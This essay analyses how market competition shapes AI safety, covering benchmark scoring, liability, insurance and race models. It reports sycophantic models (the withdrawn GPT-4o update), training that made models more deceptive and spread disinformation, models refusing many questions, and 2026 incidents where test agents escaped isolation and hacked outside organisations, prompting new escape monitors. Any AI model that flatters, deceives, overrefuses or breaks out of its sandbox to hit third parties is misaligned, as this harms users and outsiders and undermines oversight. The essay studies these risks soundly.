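A company that teaches its model to admit ignorance therefore slips down the rankings unless its rivals do the same. Separate tests for made-up facts already exist, but few developers have adopted them. Kalai and colleagues think adding another won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, so they want the people who run those benchmarks to change the scoring. That reform would be cheap because no company would have to give up sales for the sake of honesty.

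Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, whose newer model looks much better under the scoring they favour, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic. OpenAI released that more cautious model despite its lower accuracy score, so leaderboards don't fully determine what companies do.

Users themselves may also dislike "I don't know." When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in mid-2025, Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in the tests for made-up facts, which made them much less useful, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. A lawyer who might cite an invented case should prefer such a model, but someone settling an argument with friends probably wouldn't. Changing how models are scored would help the lawyer find a suitable one, but it wouldn't give other users a reason to want it.

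### When users like the worse answer

Markets may not discourage flattery even if buyers have better information. In 2023, Anthropic researchers found that five leading assistants from different companies all told users what they wanted to hear, according to The AI Downside's *Why AI Agrees With You* (2026).

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) measured how common flattery is in AI models and how it affects people. When giving advice, the 11 models tested approved of users' actions 50 percent more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

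They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering or a less flattering model. People who got the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. Some of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who never used the chatbot and has no say in its ratings.

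The experiments don't quite show that people want to be flattered. Each participant used only one version of the model, so many may have mistaken flattery for good judgement without another version to compare. A public flattery score could help users avoid flattery if they don't notice it, but would help them find the most flattering model if they notice it and enjoy it. The experiments also measured what people said straight after using the model, and someone whose friendships kept going wrong might eventually stop trusting its advice.

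OpenAI has described how user ratings can mislead a company. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published the following month, explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

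Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI's usual evidence of what customers wanted thus favoured the worse model. Public ridicule stopped the update within days, as users posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. This was a kind of market discipline, but it depended on the flattery being absurd enough to be funny. Users would have little reason to post examples of a model being slightly too encouraging about a business plan.

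A few months later, customers pushed in the other direction. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it reported was substantially less prone to flattery and made-up facts. Many users objected, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Users had other reasons to miss the old model, such as its warmth and writing style, so the protest doesn't clearly show that they wanted flattery. But a company watching it would learn that it can lose customers by making a model less agreeable.

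Developers can reduce flattery. When Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models in mid-2025, it found some flattery in all of them except OpenAI's o3. The problem persisted in late 2026. On Gray Swan's tracker, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a Google model from November, scores 17.0 percent for flattery and 30.7 percent for "dark patterns", or manipulative tactics.

### Training models to win an audience

Nobody set out to make GPT-4o flattering. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether rewarding models for beating rivals would also produce bad behaviour that nobody intended. They had models compete to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. In the sales contest, models wrote competing pitches for a product, and simulated customers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the models on the feedback from these choices.

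They used two small open models, from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, and GPT-4o mini played the audience. Their main results compare models before and after training:

| Contest | Gain | Change in bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning votes | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
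| Attracting attention | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The models became more deceptive even though they were instructed to stay truthful. On social media, disinformation nearly tripled while engagement rose modestly.

The simulated audience made deception unusually profitable. It couldn't try the product, return it, or warn anyone else, so no model lost a sale because of an earlier lie. Real customers can do all three with a faulty kettle. People who read a false claim about a politician are closer to the simulated audience, because they may never check it. Real people may also be harder or easier to fool than GPT-4o mini.

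The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of rivalry itself. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, but a company with no rivals could also train its model to sell more, and the model would probably learn some of the same tricks. Rivals add further pressure because a company that keeps its sales model honest may lose customers to one that doesn't. Measuring that pressure would require a second experiment in which the same models learn to sell without competition.

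## Who bears the harm and who keeps the benefit

A public ranking may help a shop find an agent that handles refunds reliably, but it will do much less for someone who loses her savings to a fraudster using the same agent. Even fully informed customers would have little commercial reason to pay for safeguards that protect only other people.

### Harm to people who bought nothing

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded, according to NDTV Profit. The users were the attackers, so they would have preferred weaker safeguards.

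Many other customers do care about strangers. Suppose a better filter costs $10 million a year and the company has a million subscribers, so $10 from each would cover it. A subscriber might gladly pay $10 to protect hospitals from attack, but that is only a millionth of the cost, and the company will make the same decision whether or not she pays. She can keep the $10 and hope that others pay. A government department with a $50 million contract has more influence because it can make the filter a condition of the deal.

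AI-enabled fraud against its account holders gives a bank no selfish reason to choose an AI supplier with strict safeguards, because the criminals choose their own supplier. The bank would be safer only if every company the criminals could turn to had a good filter.

Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of scams, fraud and blackmail that used AI, but little systematic data on how common or serious they are. Without that data, a court or regulator that wanted to charge AI companies for the damage wouldn't know how much to charge.

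Even a monopolist would neglect a filter that mainly protects people other than its customers. Competition worsens this neglect mainly when the filter also refuses legitimate requests, because annoyed customers can then switch to a competitor.

### A disaster larger than the company

Courts could make AI companies pay for harm to outsiders, but they can't collect more than a company has. In an example from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), someone with assets of $30,000 takes precautions as if an accident that costs others $100,000 cost only $30,000, because he can't lose more than that. A company's shareholders are in a similar position, since limited liability means they can lose their shares but not their other assets.

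The best precautions for society minimize the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. A company that is liable for all the harm but worth less than that amount can lose only what it is worth. It therefore minimizes the cost of its precautions plus the chance of an accident multiplied by its own worth. In Shavell's model, such companies take no precautions if their assets are below a certain level, and above that level they take more precautions the more they own.

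Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can spend $2 billion on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. In billions of dollars, the two calculations are:

| | Cost of safeguard | Expected harm to society | Society's total | Company's expected loss | Company's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguard | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| With safeguard | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

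The lower risk is worth $5 billion to society, far more than the safeguard costs. But the company doesn't adopt the safeguard, because it costs more than the $1 billion that the lower risk is worth to the company.

The company may also launch a product that leaves society worse off. If the product earned the company $4 billion in profit and benefited nobody else, the company would still launch it, because its own expected loss is only $2 billion. Society would be worse off even if the company used the safeguard. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

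A more valuable company has more to lose in a disaster. Anthropic, at its first-day value of about $2 trillion, would just break even on this safeguard, while OpenAI, at $852 billion, would refuse it. A pension fund with investments across the economy should want the safeguard, because a $5 trillion disaster would also hurt its other holdings. But the founders control most of the votes at Anthropic, so the fund could only try to persuade them. The calculation also leaves out the founders' consciences and their own safety, either of which might matter more to them than the share price.

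So far the company has had no rivals. Now suppose the safeguard also delays a release by a month. A company without rivals loses $0.1 billion, because most of its customers wait. A company with a close rival loses $0.7 billion, but $0.6 billion of that goes to the rival, so society as a whole still loses only $0.1 billion.

| Who decides | Value of the lower risk | Cost of the delay | Most they would pay for the safeguard |
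|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $5 billion | $0.1 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Company without rivals | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Company with a close rival | $1 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.3 billion |

Limited liability reduces what the company would pay for the safeguard by $4 billion, and competition reduces it by another $0.6 billion. Competition makes no difference if the safeguard costs $2 billion, because neither company would buy it. If it cost $0.5 billion, the company without a rival would buy it, but the competing company would not. If the delay cost the competing company more than $1 billion, it would refuse the safeguard even for free.

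The proportions depend on the invented numbers. But as the harm grows further beyond what a company is worth, limited liability causes a larger share of the shortfall, and there is less to gain from protecting the company from competition.

### Shared discoveries and weakest links

How much spillovers discourage safety research depends on how the companies' efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) distinguishes three cases and illustrates them with a city's defences. The city's safety depends on total effort if all the work on a wall adds to its strength, on the weakest builder's effort if attackers climb over the lowest point, and on the best wall if there are several.

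In an invented example, four AI companies each gain 9 if the industry avoids a disaster, and each unit of safety effort costs 1. The chance of avoiding the disaster is x/(1 + x), where x is the effort that counts. A company acting alone stops at 2 units, because more effort would cost it more than it gained. If one company's effort can protect all four, the best amount for the group is 5 units.

The last two columns change one company, which now gains only 4 from avoiding the disaster:

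| Which effort counts | Four alike, own choices | Four alike, best for the group | One cares less, own choices | One cares less, best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total, or the best | 67% | 83% | 67% | 82% |
| The weakest | 67% | 67% | 50% | 64% |

When the result depends on the companies' total effort or on the best single effort, each company would prefer that another do the work, and the shortfall grows with the number of companies. With nine companies, the choices that are best for the group would raise the chance of success to 89 percent, but the companies' own choices would leave it at 67 percent. A single owner maximizing the companies' joint profit would do the extra research, so by that benchmark the problem comes from having separate companies. Each company has even less incentive to do the research if publishing it also helps rivals win customers. The provider in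 Tsoy's model similarly collects too little safety data because much of the gain goes to the agencies.

When safety depends on whichever company makes the least effort, nobody can free-ride, because any company that cuts its effort increases its own danger. Four similar companies can therefore do as well as a single owner. But if one careless company stops at 1 unit of effort, any further effort by the others is wasted, so they cut back to its level. Varian also finds that companies can get stuck at a lower level even if they all care equally, because none has a reason to do more if it expects the rest to do little.

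Most AI issues are mixtures, but one kind of effort usually matters most:

| AI issue | Which effort counts most |
|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws in software that everyone uses | total |
| Tracking criminals who use several companies' models | total |
| Discovering how to detect deception in a model | best |
| Designing tests for dangerous abilities | best |
| Safeguards against weapons misuse | weakest |
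| Preventing loss of control | weakest |
| Protecting the industry's reputation | weakest |

Protection against weapons misuse depends on the least careful company whose model is good enough to help. A leading company's filter therefore protects people until a less careful rival catches up, which may take only a few months. For loss of control, one badly controlled system could be enough to cause the harm, as in Polborn's model.

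An issue can also move from one row to another. The first company to discover a reliable way to keep advanced models under control would solve the research problem for everyone. But paying for the discovery would not be enough, because every company would still have to use the method in its own models, even if it found the method slow or expensive. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, leaving risks that its own work cannot remove.

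### Tests that reached other companies

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, caught an AI agent that had broken into its systems. It reported the attack to the authorities and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

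OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

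The harm fell on outsiders. Anthropic's tests had no access to its customers' data and used models without the safeguards in its ordinary products. Customers could have tried Claude for months without learning anything about this danger.

OpenAI paid for its own investigation. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, puts the cost of the computing at $4 million to $15 million, probably around $7 million, though some of it may have come out of the existing research budget. The investigation found that OpenAI's agents had breached four other services. Hugging Face, which had contained the attack on its own, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to develop better defences and for the records of what the agents had done. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request.

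OpenAI may lose more from the damage to its reputation. Forlini expects the company's handling of the incident to affect its IPO price. A 1 percent fall in its $852 billion valuation would cost its owners about $8.5 billion, more than a thousand times the likely computing bill. Investors could therefore discipline a company much more severely than a court would, if they hear about the harm.

Both companies slowed some of their work. An OpenAI engineer said it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security." Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists several changes:

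- It paused outside partners' hacking tests on unreleased models, and briefly its own, and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.
- It built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempts to get out of a test and alerts a person.
- It asked partners to check that each test is isolated, tell the model what is off limits, and watch the tests as they run.

Some of these precautions look small compared with the harm they might prevent. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Forlini that he was "not really sure" why a frontier developer wouldn't constantly monitor its agents. Anthropic conceded that better checks and live monitoring could have revealed the problem sooner.

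Anthropic had not been neglecting security in general. In April, before any of this became public, it began a company-wide security effort, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing most new product features. The work included restricting access to model weights and customer data, which the company has strong reasons of its own to protect. By its own account, the effort overlooked its testing, especially the tests run by partners, where outsiders were harmed. This gap is what one would expect given the company's incentives, but Anthropic's explanation, a misunderstanding with its testing partner, is also plausible.

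The role of rivalry is harder to establish. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* connects the summer's events to the race between OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares, and quotes the campaigner Max Tegmark calling their leaders "trapped in this race to the bottom." But a company without rivals could also have left a test connected to the internet by mistake.

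The disclosures themselves created a spillover. OpenAI took most of the bad publicity, while Anthropic learned that it should check its own tests and later used details OpenAI had shared in its research.

### Whether liability and insurance can close the gap

Lawsuits sometimes make AI companies pay large sums. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over its alleged use of pirated books for training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*. The authors knew which company to sue, and Anthropic could afford the settlement.

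Victims of an AI agent are in a weaker position. Hacking is a felony when a person does it, but Forlini reports that the law is unclear on whether OpenAI's agents count as an extension of the company or as separate entities. The advocacy groups' lawsuit against Anthropic and other developers may clarify what companies owe to outsiders, but it will not help victims who don't notice a break-in, like two of the organisations affected in Anthropic's case. Heavier liability might even make a company less willing to search its records and publish what it finds.

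Hugging Face decided not to sue, although it knew what had happened and who had done it. Delangue said his company of about 200 employees had neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report on his CNN interview.

For the largest harms, a negligence rule could give companies more reason to buy safeguards than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. If courts treated the $2 billion safeguard as the minimum acceptable care, the company worth $1 trillion could either spend $2 billion and escape liability or refuse and pay $2 billion on average. It would be indifferent between the two, and a slightly richer company would buy the safeguard.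 Under strict liability, only a company worth more than $2 trillion would buy it.

Varian also favours a negligence rule when safety depends on the least careful company. Every company then has to take care, but one that expects full compensation for a shared failure has no reason to. With a legal standard, each company also knows what to expect from the others. But courts would have to decide how much care is enough, which is difficult when nobody yet knows how to control the most advanced systems. Companies that met the standard would also pay nothing for the remaining harm, so they would still launch too many dangerous products.

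Insurance could make companies pay for more of the risk in advance. At a fair price, full cover for the $5 trillion disaster would cost $10 billion without the safeguard and $5 billion with it. A company that had to buy this cover would spend $2 billion on the safeguard to save $5 billion in premiums. But it wouldn't buy the cover voluntarily, because four fifths of the premium would pay for harm that it could otherwise leave to the victims.

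Compulsory insurance works only if insurers can tell how careful a company is. If they can't, the premium is the same with or without a safeguard, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care. Shavell (2005) makes the same point in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, and warns that requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets can shut out some that ought to operate. Requiring enough assets to cover a $5 trillion disaster would shut out every AI company.

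The insurance market is far smaller than $5 trillion. In October 2025, OpenAI had as much as $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), though sources disputed the figure. That is 0.006 percent of $5 trillion. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that caused many connected losses at once. OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money instead, which would help it pay claims but would not raise its maximum loss.

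Insurers are now adding broad AI exclusions to ordinary policies while selling separate AI cover, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Cyber insurance developed in the same way. Insurers lost heavily at first, then raised prices, narrowed their cover and built better models of the risk. AI insurance may follow for common losses such as bad advice or faulty code, where each year's claims help insurers set the next year's prices, but they can't learn to price a $5 trillion disaster from yearly claims.

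Insurers may also struggle to check the precautions. In June, for example, Anthropic mistakenly believed that its partner's hacking tests were sealed off from the internet, and would have told an insurer so.

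## Whether being first pays enough to cause a rush

The race argument depends on companies benefiting from haste. Askell and colleagues assumed at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and in the careful-or-hasty example the hasty firm won 80 percent of the time. If reaching the market a month earlier brought almost no benefit, a company would have little reason to skip a month of testing, even if it competed fiercely on price.

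*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several ways an early release might benefit a company. Users' prompts and corrections help the company improve its model, which attracts more users. A company with a better model in-house can use it to build the next one faster. Customers whose AI agent has learned their habits will hesitate to start over with another company's agent. The benefit from user data may be small if rivals can get similar data or if extra data soon stops helping.

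The market evidence is mixed too. None of the leading companies' paid models has stayed ahead for long, but new models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, so even a short lead may be worth having.

### Release now or test first

Choi and colleagues model two companies, each with a product that may be unsafe. Each company can release its product immediately, or test it in the first of two periods and decide in the second whether to release it. Releasing a product reveals for certain whether it is safe, and the company withdraws an unsafe one before the second period. Tests can miss a fault but never flag a safe product as unsafe.

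A company with the market to itself earns a profit if its product is safe and pays for damage if it isn't. Two companies that release together each get half of that profit or loss. If only one releases early and its product is safe, it keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half, after its rival arrives.

Suppose tests catch every fault, each product has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, and a safe product earns 100 per period while an unsafe one loses 100. Releasing an untested product then loses 10 on average in the first period (45 − 55). Two companies that maximised joint profit would both wait, because they would learn as much from the tests as from a release.

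The reward for releasing early, which comes in the second period, equals the extra market share, k − 0.5, times the profit of 100, times the chance that both products are safe. Both must be safe because tests keep an unsafe rival product off the market, leaving no competitor to take share from. With k = 0.8, the reward is 13.5 if the products are identical, because both are safe 45 percent of the time. If their faults are unrelated, both are safe only about 20 percent of the time, and the reward is 6.1.

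A company that releases early loses 10 if it does so alone, but only 5 if its rival does too, because they split the loss. If the reward is above 10, each company releases early whatever its rival does, and if it is below 5, both wait. Between 5 and 10, each company does best by doing what the other does.

The table gives each company's expected profit over both periods. In the last column, each product has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, the tests miss a quarter of the faults, and k is only 0.6.

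| | Identical products, perfect tests | Unrelated faults, perfect tests | Identical products, weaker tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 22.5 | 34.9 | 6.9 |
| Releases early alone | 26.0 | 31.0 | 4.0 |
| Waits while its rival releases | 9.0 | 28.8 | 16.0 |
| Both release early | 17.5 | 29.9 | 10.0 |
| Result | both release | both release or both wait | both wait |

Companies are more likely to rush when their technology is similar, because a company gains more from being first when its rival is also likely to produce a working product. This matters for AI because many products build on the same few models, and the leading developers use similar methods.

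When the two companies' products have unrelated faults, both companies would rather wait, and they will if each trusts the other to. But a company that expects its rival to release early gets 29.9 by releasing early too and 28.8 by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a rush driven by fear of missing out. As in the earlier Stag Hunt, a believable promise to wait could prevent the rush. Companies with identical products instead face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by releasing early whatever its rival does.

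When tests are perfect, fear of missing out has this effect only because of the assumption that companies that split the market also split the damage. That assumption fits a faulty product better than a catastrophe, because the harm a catastrophe does to each company would not halve if two companies had released early instead of one.

### When each company wants the other to go first

With identical products and weaker tests, companies hold back instead of rushing, because each can learn whether its own product is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. A company earns 16 if its rival releases first and only 4 if it releases first itself, so neither releases. Each ends up with 6.9, but would have earned 10 if they had released together.

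Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only for the companies' profits. They also find that when an accident would do enough damage to society and the two periods matter about equally, society does best if nobody releases early, so the companies' failure to cooperate protects the public.

How these forces balance depends on how likely a product is to be unsafe. If an accident costs a company as much as one period's profit, and both periods count equally, the model gives these results:

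| Chance that a product is unsafe | Effect of rivalry on early release |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | None, because the companies would release early even if they maximised joint profit |
| 50–67% | A rush if the first company keeps enough of the market, otherwise too little entry |
| 67–73% | Too little entry |
| Above 73% | None, because nobody releases early |

At a 55 percent chance, a rush requires the first company to keep more than 61 percent of the market, and at 60 percent, more than 75 percent. The quality of the tests and the similarity of the products then determine whether the rush or the shortfall happens. These boundaries assume that companies choose the better outcome when two are possible, so fear of missing out would make rushes more common.

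The exact percentages mean little for AI because they depend on the assumed cost of an accident. If an accident cost a company nine times a period's profit, the first boundary would be 10 percent instead of 50. The pattern is more informative, because it implies that competition causes a rush only when the danger is serious enough that the companies would rather all wait, but mild enough that each would still take the risk when deciding for itself.

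Better testing gives the companies a stronger joint reason to wait, but it removes one of each company's own reasons to hold back, because they no longer need to learn from each other's mistakes. The model assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm, but nobody can withdraw an open AI model once people have downloaded it.

### Holding back as long as the rival does

In Choi and colleagues' model, companies can't respond to a rival's early release until the next period. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, lets two companies change speed at any moment. Safety, which could mean alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed pace that is slower than the companies' top speed. A disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits is possible only when the more advanced company has gone beyond what safety allows.

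Advancing its technology at top speed adds α to a company's profit growth rate, and a rival doing the same subtracts a smaller amount, β. Safety advances at a fraction g of top speed. If both companies slow to that pace, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β) of growth. A company that slows alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing at top speed.

These two amounts are the cutoffs in the model's main result. Suppose that α is 30 percent a year, β is 20 percent and g is one half, and that the risk of disaster is the same however far the companies outrun safety:

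| Yearly risk of disaster while racing | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | racing, but not lasting restraint |
| 5–15% | either racing or restraint |
| Above 15% | restraint, but not constant racing |

When the risk is low, the two companies earn more if both race than if both hold back, so neither wants an agreement. When the risk is high, constant racing is not worthwhile, even against a rival that never slows down. A company in the lead would do better to pause for a while, because a period of safety is worth more than the part of its lead it gives up.

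"Low" here means low compared with the companies' profits. At a risk of 4 percent a year, these companies would race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about one in three. The calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else, and companies that cared about those people would find it easier to hold back.

Faster safety research also makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent, because a company has less to gain by getting ahead of safety. But if safety has already fallen too far behind, a leader does better to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

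In the middle range, companies can deter each other from racing if each holds back as long as the other does and threatens to race permanently if the other starts. This threat works only if each company can see what the other is doing. AI companies develop models in private before releasing them, so a company could race in secret and build a lead that it would keep after being found out.

Secrecy matters less when the risk is higher. In the same example, if the companies discount future profits by 20 percent a year and the yearly risk is 6 percent, restraint holds only if a company can't hide its progress for more than about eight months. If the yearly risk is 10 percent, restraint holds even if progress can stay hidden for up to four years, and above 15 percent it holds no matter how long progress stays hidden. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore suggests that companies could benefit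 from letting embedded evaluators see their internal models, as Anthropic has begun to do.

Some leaders of AI companies have said publicly that they would slow down if others did. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine why in *Racing to Ruin*.

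In this model, a company that stops can't start again, and the danger comes only from developing new technology, not from using existing technology. When the danger is high compared with the profit from further progress, each company wants to stop if its rival stops and continue otherwise.

In this model, the race has a limit if each company sees immediately when the other stops. The limit is the point where a company would stop even if it wrongly believed that its rival had just stopped and left it free to pull ahead. A company that stops there knows its rival will notice and have no reason to go on alone. The race may end sooner, but not before the point where a company with no serious rival would stop. If a rival's progress cuts a company's profit by the same proportion however advanced the company is, the two points are the same, and competition takes the technology no further than a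 company with no serious rival would.

This reassuring result depends on how quickly each company can detect that the other has stopped, and on how much it trusts the other to stop at all. If detection is too slow or trust is too low, both may race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, faster detection can do harm, because a company may wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first. Stopping early becomes attractive again only when detection is faster still.

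### How large the reward would have to be

Gan instead assumes that companies race, and works out how much being first would have to be worth to explain it. In his scenario, three companies put half of their computing power into making models more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of a catastrophe such as losing control of AI.

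The 18-month and 75 percent figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan uses them as an illustration, and several of his other inputs are assumptions, so his results describe one scenario and are not a prediction.

Two forces make the companies hurry. One is the contest for a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. The other is that each company ignores the losses its haste may inflict on the other two. Gan calculates what happens without one or both of these forces:

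| Is there a reward for arriving first? | Does each company ignore its rivals' losses? | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| yes | no | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| no | yes | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| no | no | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last row shows what the companies would choose if they maximised joint profit through a common rule. That choice cuts the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points.

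The share of this gap that the contest explains depends on the order in which Gan removes the two forces. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap. If he first makes companies count their rivals' losses, removing the contest lowers it from 33 to 6 percent, which is 39 percent of the gap. The two shares average 65 percent.

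The order in which the two forces are removed matters because they multiply each other. A company that ignores its two rivals' losses counts only a third of the damage it may do, so every gain from speed, including the prize, weighs three times as much relative to the damage it counts. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when removed first and 20 percent when removed second. The average is 44 percent, so the contest is no longer the larger cause.

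None of this shows that companies gain by being first. Gan chose how sensitive the contest is to timing so that the companies in his model would race at the speed he had assumed. In the main scenario, this requires a one-year lead to multiply a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company a year ahead of two equal rivals would then win the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three were level. If the contest were half as sensitive, the period would last 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent.

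Slowing down helps in Gan's model only because the companies learn more about safety in the extra time. Without that learning, delay would only prolong the danger, and even companies that maximised joint profit would not slow down. The model also leaves out what companies earn from customers in the meantime, which in reality might give them a reason either to hurry or to move computing power away from research.

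### Changing the number of companies or the rules

Gan then varies the scenario:

| Change to the scenario | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Two companies | 53% |
| Four or five companies | 81% |
| One company slows to the joint-profit pace | 57% |
| Every company spends 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5% | 54% |
| The same, with a common rule on speed | 4% |
| Every company publishes its capability findings at once | 6% |

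More companies make the race worse because each newcomer is another rival that might take the prize. Gan assumes that newcomers bring their own chips, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached a similar result by splitting fixed resources among more firms. If each newcomer also adds its own danger, individual companies may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which range from one company to five.

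When one company slows to the joint-profit pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability from 50 to 35 percent. This unilateral slowdown achieves only 27 percent of what the common rule would. It lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, but the company gives up most of its chance of the prize.

In Gan's model, publishing every capability finding immediately works as well as a common rule. Nobody can get ahead, and a company that speeds up the shared technology faces all the danger it adds, not just a third of it. Real releases of open models differ from this ideal because they come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish. The catastrophe he models is a loss of control, so his result doesn't account for criminals misusing an open model.

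Choi and colleagues also favour public support for open models, because it would weaken the first-mover advantage. But sharing findings would probably also make the companies' products more alike, which makes a rush more likely in Choi and colleagues' own model. Similarity stops mattering only if the first-mover advantage disappears completely, as in Gan's ideal case. A partly open industry might therefore benefit less than either model suggests.

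Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, under which six AI and chip companies accept safety audits but no limit on speed. He finds that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from hurrying as it did before.

The audits could still be worthwhile if they led companies to do more safety work. Raising safety's share of computing power to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe more than one company's restraint does, even though the companies also race faster. Gan doesn't model how well the audits work, so he can't say whether they would lead to such an increase.

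### Racing for two pounds

Theorists can assume how companies respond to a reward for rushing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, describes an experiment that checked how people respond. Of the people recruited online, 340 completed the task, each playing a company racing against one other person.

In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

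Unsafe choices put the winner's earnings at risk, but not the losers'. A winner who had always chosen unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. One who had chosen unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

The middle columns below show what a player would earn on average by making the same choice in every round. The last column shows what people did from the second round onwards:

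| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose unsafe would earn about a ninth as much as two who always chose safe, yet people still chose unsafe more than half the time. One reason may be that a single unsafe choice is enough to beat a player who always chooses safe. In a nine-round race, a player who does this has a 90 percent chance of keeping the whole prize and earns about 99 points on average.

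The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. People's willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. But a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, chose the unsafe option more often than the other two groups.

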